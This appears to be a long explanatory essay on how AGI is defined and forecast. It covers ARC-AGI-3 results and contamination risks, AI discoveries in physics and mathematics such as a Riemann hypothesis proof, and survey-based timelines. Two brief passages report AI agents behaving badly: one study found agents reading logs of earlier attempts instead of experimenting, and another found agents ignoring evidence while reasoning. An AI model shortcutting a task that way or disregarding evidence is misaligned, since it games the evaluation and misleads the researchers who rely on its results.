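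A leak is possible because ARC Prize has to send the semi-private games to a company's servers to test its models. *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges a small risk of this. Leaked information could be valuable. In *ARC-AGI Arcade*, the software company Agno reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 37% on public games without help and 96% with notes that GPT-5.6 had made while playing. A model trained on such notes would look like a very fast learner. But there is no direct evidence that this happened with the semi-private games, and a leak would not easily explain why models from three companies all reached 97% or more within about ten weeks, since each company would have had to benefit from one.

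Training on similar games is harder to dismiss. The 25 public games have been available to everyone since March 2026, and a company could generate thousands of similar ones. In April *ARC-AGI-3* argued that models reason well only in fields where they have enough background knowledge and can check their answers automatically. Small games with a clear way of winning are ideal for training with automatic checks. ARC Prize tries to discount scores from systems built for its games, but it can't inspect what OpenAI, Google or Anthropic trained their models on. The rapid rise in all three companies' scores is consistent with either deliberate training on games or general improvement in models' ability to carry out long tasks, and the change of harness accounts for part of it either way.

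Astra's notes would still be genuine after such training. A chess player who has learned 50 other board games still has to work out the rules of the next one, though the practice will probably make this faster. The private games differ from the public ones, and Astra could not have beaten people on nearly every level by replaying solutions to other games. It therefore probably found rules that were new to it, which is system-centric generalization. Whether it also generalized in Chollet's stricter, developer-aware sense depends on what its developers had prepared it for, and they have not published enough for outsiders to judge.

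New games would help separate the explanations. If ARC Prize built a set of games after a model's release and tested the model on it once, a large drop from its earlier score would suggest a leak. To find out how much the score depends on practice with this type of game, evaluators would have to change the type, for example by adding chance, hidden information or a goal that shifts during play. If Astra then needed as much exploration as a beginner, most of its skill would presumably be specific to small games with fixed rules.

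### Why ARC Prize does not call it AGI

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model "saaturates" ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize agrees that Astra is a sudden, large improvement and meaningful progress toward generalization, but says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently. The games in ARC-AGI-3 are small and have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world.

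ARC Prize says it warned at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, which counters the charge that critics are moving the goalposts again. Its position is also logically sound, because a system might learn these games and still be unable to learn plumbing, even though any system that can learn every human skill should be able to learn the games. The disadvantage is that only failure on an ARC benchmark gives a clear answer about whether a system is AGI. ARC Prize says it aims to measure the remaining gap between AI and AGI, which requires new versions as AI improves. By that approach, AGI would arrive when nobody could design a fair new test that people pass and machines fail.

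Such tests now last much less time. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years, while AI scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 99.9% in about six months. In its report on Astra, ARC Prize says it is considering how to evaluate "recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation" in the next generation of benchmarks. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems making better AI systems. Few members of the public could do that in a 90-minute session, so a test of it would need a different human baseline, or none.

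## Do language models find patterns outside their training?

Astra's notes suggest that it worked out the rules of unfamiliar games as it played, but outsiders can't tell how much its training had prepared it for them. The same doubt applies to most of what language models do. Developers train them on much of what people have published, so when a model produces something that seems new, it may have discovered a pattern or recombined parts of its training text.

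Recombining known ideas can lead to a discovery, as it did when Newton combined Kepler's work on orbits with Galileo's on falling bodies. Recombination counts against a model only if the training text already contained the combination, or came so close that little was left to find. To check this, researchers can train a model on data they fully control, change the rules of a familiar task so that remembered answers fail, or pose problems that nobody has solved.

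### How a model can learn a rule after training

A language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed once training ends. The model can still pick up a rule from the text it is given, which researchers call in-context learning. Suppose a user tells a model that the dax of 3 is 7, the dax of 5 is 11 and the dax of 10 is 21, and asks for the dax of 8. A capable model will answer 17, because doubling the number and adding one fits all three examples. The word "dax" is invented, so the model can't have memorized the answer.

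The mechanism behind this is attention, which lets the network use earlier words in the text as it processes each new one. An induction head, one of the simplest circuits researchers have identified, finds an earlier appearance of the current word and makes the word that followed it more likely to come next. If a story introduces a Captain Vorlin Tesk, the next "Vorlin" makes "Tesk" a likely continuation, even if the name appears nowhere in the training data. The dax example requires more than copying, and researchers understand such cases less well.

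The model learned doubling and adding one in training, so the three examples may only have helped it select one rule from the many it already knew. Solomonoff induction also selects a rule, but from every possible rule. A language model has a limited set to draw on, and the closer the right rule is to one it has already practised, the less it has discovered.

The other route is long reasoning. The model writes down a hypothesis, checks its implications against the data and revises it if they disagree. The model reads its earlier steps before writing the next, so it can find rules too complicated to spot in one step. This works best when something other than the model can check the results. For AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, people chose the problem and wrote code to score possible solutions. A language model proposed changes to a program, the code scored each version, and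 the best versions went back into the prompt. The system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 that had been the standard of comparison.

Neither route changes the weights, so the model loses the rule when the conversation ends unless someone saves it.

### Good predictions, wrong physics

Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained the ellipses with his law of gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network would make the same step. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on simulated orbits from ten million solar systems. The network was given only lists of positions and learned to predict the next one. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from guessing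 that the planet would stay where it was.

Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the network had found Newton's law of gravity, under which the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. They trained the network a little further to output forces instead of positions, reasoning that a network that had learned Newtonian mechanics would need only a few examples. They gave it 1% of the true forces for our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly.

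In a larger version of the test, they used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. They applied it to the network's force predictions for five samples of solar systems and got five different laws, none of them Newton's. One was

$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\, m_1))$$

which doesn't mention distance at all. The search itself was not to blame. When Vafa and colleagues gave a simple algorithm the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

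A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so nobody could calculate the force on it from its positions alone. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this in the larger test by including two true force values from each solar system in the extra training. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, but that network didn't recover Newton's law either.

Experiments with the board game Othello suggest what such networks learn instead. A transformer trained on records of games chose legal moves 99.9% of the time. When Vafa and colleagues gave networks extra training to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions often had pieces in the wrong places but allowed the same legal moves as the real board. The networks had learned enough about the position to predict the next move, which was all their original training rewarded.

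*From Kepler to Newton* gives a more hopeful account of the orbits. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blamed part of the failure on how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had sorted each coordinate into one of 7,000 bins and treated the bins as separate symbols, so at the start of training two neighbouring positions were as unrelated as any other two. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added random noise to the positions during training so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions the network could see, and measured how accurately they could read different quantities from its internal activity. A perfect reading scores 1:

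| Past positions the network could see | Score for gravitational forces | Score for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network calculated something close to Newton's forces when given a short stretch of past data, but fitted Kepler's ellipses when given a long one. The version that fitted ellipses made better long-range predictions.

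So the same kind of network can find either pattern, but Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew that Newton's law needs only the present position and the previous one. By the developer-aware standard, they deserve much of the credit for the discovery. They also admit that their method of reading the network works only for someone who knows what to look for.

The ellipse is also a real regularity, and it may be the more useful one for a network trained only on orbits. Newton's law becomes clearly better when the same rule must also cover falling apples. The experiment therefore shows that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee that a model has found the deeper pattern. It is weaker evidence about models trained on many subjects.

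In 2025, Vafa and colleagues tested three such models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's positions at 450 moments, with the true force at ten of them, and asked for the missing values. They told the models that the planet was orbiting the sun but not that the values were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. Newton's law must have appeared many times in the training data of all three, so they failed to recognize a familiar pattern rather than to discover a new one. The test covered only five solar systems, and the models are now more than a year old.

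### A fact that no document states

A language model can also learn facts that its training documents don't state. In work from 2024 cited by Vafa and colleagues, Johannes Treutlein and others gave language models further training on scattered pieces of evidence about a hidden fact. In one experiment, each document gave the distance between a known city and a city that appeared only under a code name. Afterwards the model could identify the unnamed city as Paris and answer questions about it without writing out any reasoning, although no document had identified it. The method was unreliable, especially for smaller models and more complicated facts.

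This is stronger than finding a sentence in the training text, because the model had to combine many documents. But it already had plenty of information about Paris and only had to use the distances to identify the city. Picking out a known possibility from clues is clever, but it doesn't require discovering a new kind of pattern.

Such results also make it less clear what "outside its training" means. A regularity can be in the training data without appearing in any one document, and without any person having noticed it. A model that extracts it may have found a pattern that is new to everyone, even though the model was trained on the data.

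### Familiar tasks with changed rules

Researchers can also separate recall from reasoning by altering a familiar task. GSM-Symbolic, a test from 2024, changed the names and numbers in school arithmetic problems. Models of the time became less reliable and did much worse when a problem contained an irrelevant remark. Developers have long since replaced those models, so the result is mainly useful as an example of the method.

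Recent tests use altered laws of physics. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier test, NewtonBench, with 324 tasks based on modified versions of standard physical laws. Leading models solved about 30% of the complex tasks, and slight errors in the measurements cut their performance in half. Wiemann and colleagues thought even these tasks revealed too much, because each law kept its general form and the relevant quantities were already known.

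Researchers built 22 simulated worlds with strange physics. In some, forces fade unusually fast with distance or change over time. Others contain invisible particles or extra dimensions. A model chooses where to place test particles and how fast they start moving, then receives slightly inaccurate measurements of their paths. After several rounds, it has to explain the physics in words and write a program that predicts the motion of particles it has not seen. It passes only if the predictions are accurate and the explanation scores at least 90% from another language model, which uses a marking guide written by people.

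These are the results for the four strongest commercial models in the study:

| Model | Worlds passed in one attempt | Worlds passed at least once in five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.7% | 36.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.9% | 4.5% |

Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both did better when they chose their own experiments than when the experiments were random, so they were doing more than fitting curves to the data they were given. They failed mostly in worlds with hidden structure. In one case, a model missed a force that changed over time because it hadn't taken measurements at enough different moments.

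The two models also failed in different ways. GPT-5.5 predicted more accurately, but its explanations stopped improving after about four rounds, while Opus 4.7's kept getting better. Wiemann and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.5 tended to settle on a law early and then adjust the numbers in it. Like the network that fitted ellipses, GPT-5.5 found a formula that predicted well without finding the reason it worked.

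A score of 50% isn't necessarily low. The main results include no human physicists for comparison, and many people with a physics degree might do worse. The worlds are also more familiar than they look. Their designers borrowed ideas such as invisible matter from real physics, and told the models that the laws might differ from ours. A model could therefore pass by recognizing which known idea applied, though it would still have to work that out from its own experiments, as scientists often do.

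All of these models predate the summer of 2026, and the gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 shows how quickly such results go out of date. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had both scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, so models can do poorly on one kind of unfamiliar task and still do moderately well on another, where their knowledge of physics presumably helped.

A correct answer can also come from bad reasoning. According to Wiemann and colleagues, another study from 2026 examined the written reasoning of AI agents in eight scientific fields. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of cases and revised their conclusions after a refutation in only 26%, even when they reached the right answer. A model's written reasoning is an imperfect record of its calculations, so the true figures could be better or worse. But if a model reaches the right law while ignoring the evidence for it, the answer probably came partly from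 prior knowledge.

These tests need careful controls. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) lets models explore simulated rooms that each break one physical law. It also includes a room with normal physics, which matters because a model that expects a trick could report a strange law where there is none. The British research agency ARIA (2026) asked agents to discover the rules of hidden worlds and found that, if old logs were visible, the agents sometimes tried to read about previous attempts instead of experimenting.

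### From Erdős problems to Navier–Stokes

According to the AGI Society, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Those problems have known answers. A problem that nobody has solved protects better against memorized answers, if it really is unsolved.

Some of the first claims involved the thousand or more problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *AI首次獨立破解30年數學懸案* (2025), in the Taiwanese science magazine 科學人, reports that the company Harmonic said its system Aristotle had solved problem 124 without human help. The problem had been open for nearly 30 years, though some problems stay open mainly because few people have tried them. Aristotle wrote its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website about the Erdős problems, was impressed that Aristotle had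 done this unaided, but he noted that the solution was short and fairly easy and might have been in the training data.

People did more of the work on problem 367. The mathematician Wouter van Doorn contributed the main idea, an argument against part of the conjecture, but his argument depended on an unproved identity. Terence Tao of UCLA gave the identity to Google's Gemini Deep Think, which proved it in ten minutes. Tao rewrote the proof so that people could follow it, and Boris Alexeev used Aristotle to translate it into Lean.

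The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* describes a case from the same month that bears more directly on recombination. The Swiss mathematician Johannes Schmitt reported that GPT-5 had solved an open problem unaided, using techniques from a different part of algebraic geometry instead of the usual ones. The techniques already existed, but their use here surprised a specialist. The result had not yet been peer-reviewed.

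Progress in 2026 was much faster. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* dates the speedup from May, when OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In September OpenAI claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000.

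According to the AGI Society, OpenAI said that an unreleased model stronger than Astra produced the Navier–Stokes proof, and that Astra then formalized and verified it. On 10 September the proof had not yet been independently checked. By late November Understanding AI described the problem as solved, and Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had announced a stronger result. They had been working on a rival proof in September, so people were also close to the answer.

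In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, which Understanding AI counts as 706 significant results. OpenAI warned that manuscripts without formal proofs might contain errors. Even if a fair number do, it is hard to explain so many results on different problems as lucky finds in the training text.

Outside mathematics, it can be harder to say what the model contributed. In September 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that researchers in Copenhagen had been studying the system for four years and said they had shared their findings with Claude. If those findings contained the main idea, Claude may have contributed by recognizing its importance or filling in details. An account of an AI discovery should therefore include what people typed into the model, although outsiders rarely see this.

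### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, says that the important zeros of a certain function, which control how the prime numbers are spread out, all lie on one line. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof of it he had developed with an internal version of Claude.

Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the proof language and its main library of mathematics, confirmed the proof the following day. They established that all 175,187 files of code worked, that the theorem it proved was the actual Riemann hypothesis, and that it used no extra assumptions. Several independently written programs checked the logic, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no error. An undetected mistake now seems very unlikely.

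Official recognition will take longer because the Clay Institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians before it awards its prize. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute has not decided whether a proof that relied so heavily on AI can win. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said the rules came from "a pre-AI era".

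Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks. By his account, he steered the project toward a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. The proof uses a chain of constructions known as theta lifts. In an example given in International Business Times UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting that the chain's length be the square root of a quantity in the argument.

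This division of labour makes it hard to credit the discovery to the model alone. A specialist chose the approach, which may have been the most important step. But Alpöge could not have supplied ideas that he did not understand, so at least some of the new mathematics came from Claude. There was also a recent result to build on. OpenAI had announced a proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, on 6 October, according to Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating still called the full result a "very big leap forward".

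Mathematicians don't yet know how original the ideas are. In March, Tao had said that a proof would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between seemingly unrelated areas. A new connection is a recombination, and mathematicians would value it as highly as anything in their subject. Understanding AI reported that the proof was too long and rough for anyone to say whether it contained insights useful elsewhere. Brian Conrad criticized Alpöge for releasing the proof without fully understanding it, according to *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026). Conrad had supervised the doctorate of Alessandro Masullo, who released his own unfinished proof the same day, after nearly 12 years of work without AI.

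The original proof had about 17.4 million lines of Lean. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000, according to the newsletter thezvi. The 99.6% reduction suggests that most of the first version was routine or repetitive. The shorter proof is also closer to a pattern, in the sense of a short description, and its ideas should be easier for people to find.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns problems that people had already stated, but one smaller result is an exception. Anthropic reports that someone had earlier asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it produced new results related to mathematicians' previous work and recommended that a number theorist check them. Two Anthropic mathematicians did so, and another staff member worked with Claude on a proof in Lean. Nobody had asked for those results, so they are a better example of an unanticipated pattern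 than the famous proof, although they came from a search that a person had started.

Mathematics is also unusually well suited to the second route, long reasoning with checks. A model can try thousands of arguments and use Lean to reject the bad ones, and developers can use the same checks in training. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. The proofs are strong evidence that language models can find things that were not in their training text, but not evidence of how well models do where answers are hard to check.

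### The 1911 test

Hassabis has proposed a test that would avoid the argument about what a model had read. He suggests training a model only on what people knew up to about 1911 and seeing whether it can come up with general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) likewise proposes judging AI by whether it can independently rediscover scientific breakthroughs.

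This test is appealing because we know the answer and the model doesn't. Deriving general relativity would also take more than fitting data. In 1911, Newton's theory could explain all but a few observations, the best known exception being a small drift in Mercury's orbit. Einstein got most of the way by thinking about why gravity and acceleration feel the same, and by giving up the assumption that space is flat. A model that did this would have found a new framework, not just a new formula within the old one.

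Several groups have trained models on old texts, though apparently none has produced general relativity. According to AI Productivity, a developer named Hla trained a 3.3-billion-parameter model on about 22 billion tokens of pre-1900 text. He filtered out references to Einstein, relativity and quantum mechanics, and trained the model further on about 2,600 physics texts by authors such as Newton and Maxwell. He then gave it the experimental observations that led to quantum theory.

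Choosing those observations gives away part of the discovery. Physicists in 1900 had thousands of results, most of them irrelevant, and nobody could tell them which ones would overturn the old theory. A fair test would include the irrelevant results too. The model also needed about 53,000 question-and-answer pairs to learn how to respond to prompts. If a modern model or person wrote these pairs, they could contain later ideas.

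Leaks are also hard to rule out in the old texts, since a scanned book may have a recent introduction. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests historical models with questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. A model that can name an event from after its cutoff must have seen later text. Most of the models showed fairly little knowledge of events after their cutoffs, but the paper warns that this is not enough to exclude leaks. A model could learn about an old event from a modern account of it, and its correct answer would not reveal the leak.

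A model with only basic training can't report its own cutoff, the date when its training texts end, so asking it doesn't help. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) tries to measure the cutoff of a model of classical Chinese from how well the model predicts texts about different years. But other models of old Chinese texts gave similar readings whether or not their training texts stopped at 1840, so the readings alone can't confirm the cutoff.

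Only a pass would be informative. Little text survives from before 1911 by modern standards, and a model trained on it will be much weaker than Astra for that reason alone. Nearly every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed too, and they were certainly intelligent. The significance of a pass would also depend on the exact training cutoff. In 1907 Einstein published the idea that gravity and acceleration are equivalent, and in 1911 he predicted that gravity bends light. A model trained on those papers would have a large advantage over one whose training data ended in 1905.

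Researchers can avoid training a special model by disguising a known discovery as a puzzle. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrite landmark ideas without their technical terms and ask models to work out the solutions. This is much cheaper, but a model that learned the idea in training can still recognize it, just as someone who has studied relativity will recognize a falling lift however the puzzle describes it.

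In 2025 Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggested testing a model on a discovery too recent for it to have read about. He was looking for something like a student who questions what everyone else has missed, rather than one who can answer every question. With open problems in mathematics, a model can't have read the answer because nobody knows it yet, but these problems don't test whether the model can come up with the question. Nobody had asked Einstein in 1911 to replace flat space with curved space, and a model that made that choice for itself would have done something that proving the Riemann hypothesis wouldn't require.

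## What each definition implies for forecasts

A forecast that AGI will arrive by 2030 depends on a definition of AGI as well as a guess about how fast AI will improve. The definition can matter more than the guess, because AGI already exists by some definitions and may be decades away by others.

### One model, many verdicts

Three researchers whom Musser quotes after Astra's release would date AGI differently. Blaise Agüera y Arcas puts it in the past, saying, "We got AGI when we started to have language." He thinks predicting the next word of any text takes so much knowledge of the world that a system that masters it can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, expects a truly intelligent system to be more compact than a person and to learn and reason better despite having read far less. Ben Goertzel, who has used Astra, says it only does faster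 what he could do himself and lacks a creative spark.

If AGI already exists, as Agüera y Arcas holds, the only thing left to forecast is how capable it will become. By Bach's definition, a small model that matched Astra after reading a few hundred books would be a major step toward AGI, while a bigger model with higher scores might not bring it any closer.

The AGI Society made a more systematic comparison in a table that lists Astra's results beside the tests researchers have proposed since Turing. One of them, the Lovelace Test, requires a system to create something its designers can't explain from its design, which is close to the pattern-finding definition. For this test and Turing's, the table cites evidence only from earlier GPT models. Nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some of the other proposed abilities.

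The available scores vary widely. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest problems, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. A forecaster who had chosen the mathematics test as the sign of AGI would now say it had arrived, and one who had chosen AutomationBench would disagree.

The AGI Society also warns against adding up the achievements of different systems. A stronger, unreleased model produced OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, so the proof doesn't show what Astra can do. Forecasting questions should therefore specify whether a single system has to pass every test.

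In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, J. E. Aguilera Briones sorted definitions of AGI by what counts as an achievement under each. He then asked which of them would support the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

| What the definition counts | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Yes |
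| Position in a scheme of capabilities | No |
| A profile of mental abilities | No |
| Efficiency in acquiring skills | No |
| Replacing human labour | Unclear without evidence about jobs |
| Nothing, because AGI is not a useful yes-or-no category | Gives no verdict |

This result is less surprising than it looks because the claim is only about performance. Aguilera Briones also chose and scored the definitions alone, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, when the best entry in ARC Prize's contest solved 24% of the private puzzles. The verdict on skill acquisition would therefore be less clear today.

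The framework's other part is probably more useful to forecasters. It covers who wrote a definition, who may change it, who decides whether a system has met it, and who gains from a particular verdict. If one company fills all of these roles, forecasting when it will announce AGI partly involves predicting its business plans.

### Ten tasks and a bet

At the end of 2024, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, and Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, bet on what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. They agreed in advance on a list of ten tasks and, according to the AGI Society, treat success at eight or more as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI.

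Many people can do some of the tasks, such as following the plot of a new film or learning the basics of an unfamiliar video game within hours. Others take professional skill, such as writing a legal brief without inventing any cases. Three require Pulitzer-level books, Oscar-level screenplays and Nobel-level scientific discoveries. A system that failed those three could pass at most seven tasks, which is below the threshold.

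In his reaction to Astra, quoted in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus wrote that as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026) objects that several of the tasks describe superintelligence, not AGI. The consultancy also points out that Marcus helped develop Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI, and accuses him of shifting the debate to the harder list.

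Forrester is right that the bar is too high. Hardly any human could do eight of these tasks, so failing at them is weak evidence about whether a system is as general as a person. The complaint that the standard has shifted is weaker, because the bet is older than the definition. The list is useful to forecasters because both sides accepted a deadline and a threshold before they knew the result, although someone will still have to judge what counts as worthy of a Pulitzer.

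### Every task and every occupation

Since 2016, the research project AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. It asks some of them about "high-level machine intelligence", which AI Impacts defines as AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks others about the full automation of labour, meaning that for any occupation someone could build machines to do the work better and more cheaply than people. These are the years by which the combined answers gave a 50% chance:

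| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* describes the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (2026) presents the latest survey. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the dates of that latest survey.

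The two questions should produce nearly the same answer, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that could do every task better than people could presumably do every job. Slow adoption by employers can't explain the gap between the answers, since both questions are about what machines could do. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, though the different definitions and wording may contribute.

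Perhaps researchers take "every task" to mean a set of separate items, like the questions in a benchmark, while "every occupation" makes them think of a nurse or an electrician dealing with whatever turns up that day. If so, their forecasts for tasks would be about breadth, and their forecasts for occupations would also account for handling the unexpected. This guess would explain why people who expect machines to master the tasks don't expect them to master the jobs.

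News reports and AI companies usually quote the earlier date. AI Impacts admitted in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) that its headline figure was biased because it left out the answers about occupations. Its later reanalysis, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, combines the two questions. This is better than ignoring one of them, but an average of two conflicting answers is hard to interpret, so readers should see both dates.

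Between the 2022 and 2024 surveys, the forecast date for tasks moved 17 years closer and the date for occupations 66 years closer. However researchers interpret the two questions, they have become much less confident that the hard parts of human work will keep needing humans.

AI Impacts collected the newest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, so the respondents had not seen ARC-AGI-3, let alone Astra. About 10% of the researchers it invited replied. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts sampled. If those staff expect faster progress, the survey's dates may be too late. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns of the opposite bias, since people who choose to work on AI may be unusually optimistic about it.

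### Dates under other definitions

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. Under its demanding definition, AGI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If it did arrive by then, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction. For the experts, this implies roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so the date by which AGI has an even chance of arriving is later than 2050.

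In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He puts the chance of reaching it at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes a poll of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews in October. Under the poll's definition, AGI had to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-educated person, including tasks unlike those in its original training. Of the respondents, 22.3% said that AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five years.

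| What counts as AGI | Who answered | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| A wide range of intellectual tasks, including untrained ones | 103 researchers, October 2026 | About 2030 |
| 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Scott Alexander | 2034 |
| Every task | AI researchers, December 2024 | 2042 |
| Every mainly non-physical occupation, at the 90th percentile | Expert panel, spring 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
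| Every occupation | AI researchers, December 2024 | 2098 |

Definitions explain only part of these differences. The Forecasting Research Institute's standard excludes physical work, so it should be easier to meet than "every task". Yet its panel, which answered more than a year later, gave a date eight years further away. The choice of experts must also matter, and people again seem to give later dates when a question mentions occupations.

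The October poll was small, and some of its answers seem to conflict. About 66% of respondents thought AGI existed or would exist within five years, while 52.4% thought it required a fundamental breakthrough. At least 18% must have given both answers, so they either expect the breakthrough soon or hold contradictory views.

### Extending a trend

Someone who defines AGI by breadth can forecast it by extending the trend in existing results. Alexander relies largely on task length. The research group METR measures this by how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes about half the time. For example, if a model could do 16-hour tasks and that length doubled every four months, models would reach a working month of 160 hours after 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months. If each doubling took seven months, it would take nearly two years.

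A smooth trend can give a false date if the definition depends on the slowest ability. The total score under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition rose from 27% for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 57% for GPT-5 in August 2025. A straight line through those two points reaches 100% in early 2029. But three of the ten domains did not improve, including long-term memory storage, which stayed at zero, so the same method gives no date for that domain. Since the definition requires full marks in every domain, a forecaster should pay most attention to the ones that have not improved.

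Alexander recognizes this danger and says that AI could get stuck on memory and continuous learning in a way that written notes can't fix, or that a shortage of computing power around 2028 could slow progress. The trend could also speed up if AI systems begin to do much of the research themselves. He considers this one of the biggest gaps in his forecast and doubts that anyone else knows how fast progress would then be.

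OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, so revenue is a natural measure to watch for someone who accepts that definition. Customers usually stop paying for work that is no use to them. Alexander notes that AI companies' revenue has grown faster than that of personal computer companies at the same stage. But revenue may lag far behind ability. He gives only a 50% chance that AI will actually do half of knowledge-work jobs within ten years of the first AI that *could* do 90% of them.

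A stricter sign of AGI would be that, for almost any job, you would rather hire an AI than a person. Todd considers this definition in *Do we already have AGI?* and says that AI has clearly not met it. Some people reply that the models are already intelligent enough and lack only the right software around them. Todd answers that some of the missing skills seem to be in the models themselves, and that AGI has not been built until someone builds that software.

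### Waiting for a jump

Forecasters who define AGI as the ability to find unanticipated patterns have fewer trends to extend, because a test is a weaker measure of performance on unfamiliar problems once developers have prepared for it. The relevant evidence is how quickly a finished model learns something its developers did not plan for, and scores on tests of this ability can stay flat for years and then jump.

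When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026 and the best models scored below 1%, Chollet said that any rapid improvement would be real progress toward AGI, according to Semafor. By that standard, the rise to 62.7% on the Standard harness within months was real progress. He deserves credit for setting the standard beforehand, but he did not say how much progress such a rise would represent or when AGI would follow.

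Part of the jump comes from the scoring rule. ARC Prize squares the ratio of human moves to AI moves, so a model that cuts its moves on a level by three quarters can raise its score on that level from about 6% to 100%.

The games also demand several abilities at once, which ARC Prize lists as exploring, building a model of how the game works, identifying the goal, and planning how to reach it. If a player needs all four to finish a level and succeeds at each half the time, it will finish about 6% of levels, assuming the four are independent. If it succeeds at each 90% of the time, it will finish about 66%. A forecaster who saw only the final score would miss most of the improvement until the end, so it helps to record how many levels a model completes, how many moves it takes and where it gets stuck.

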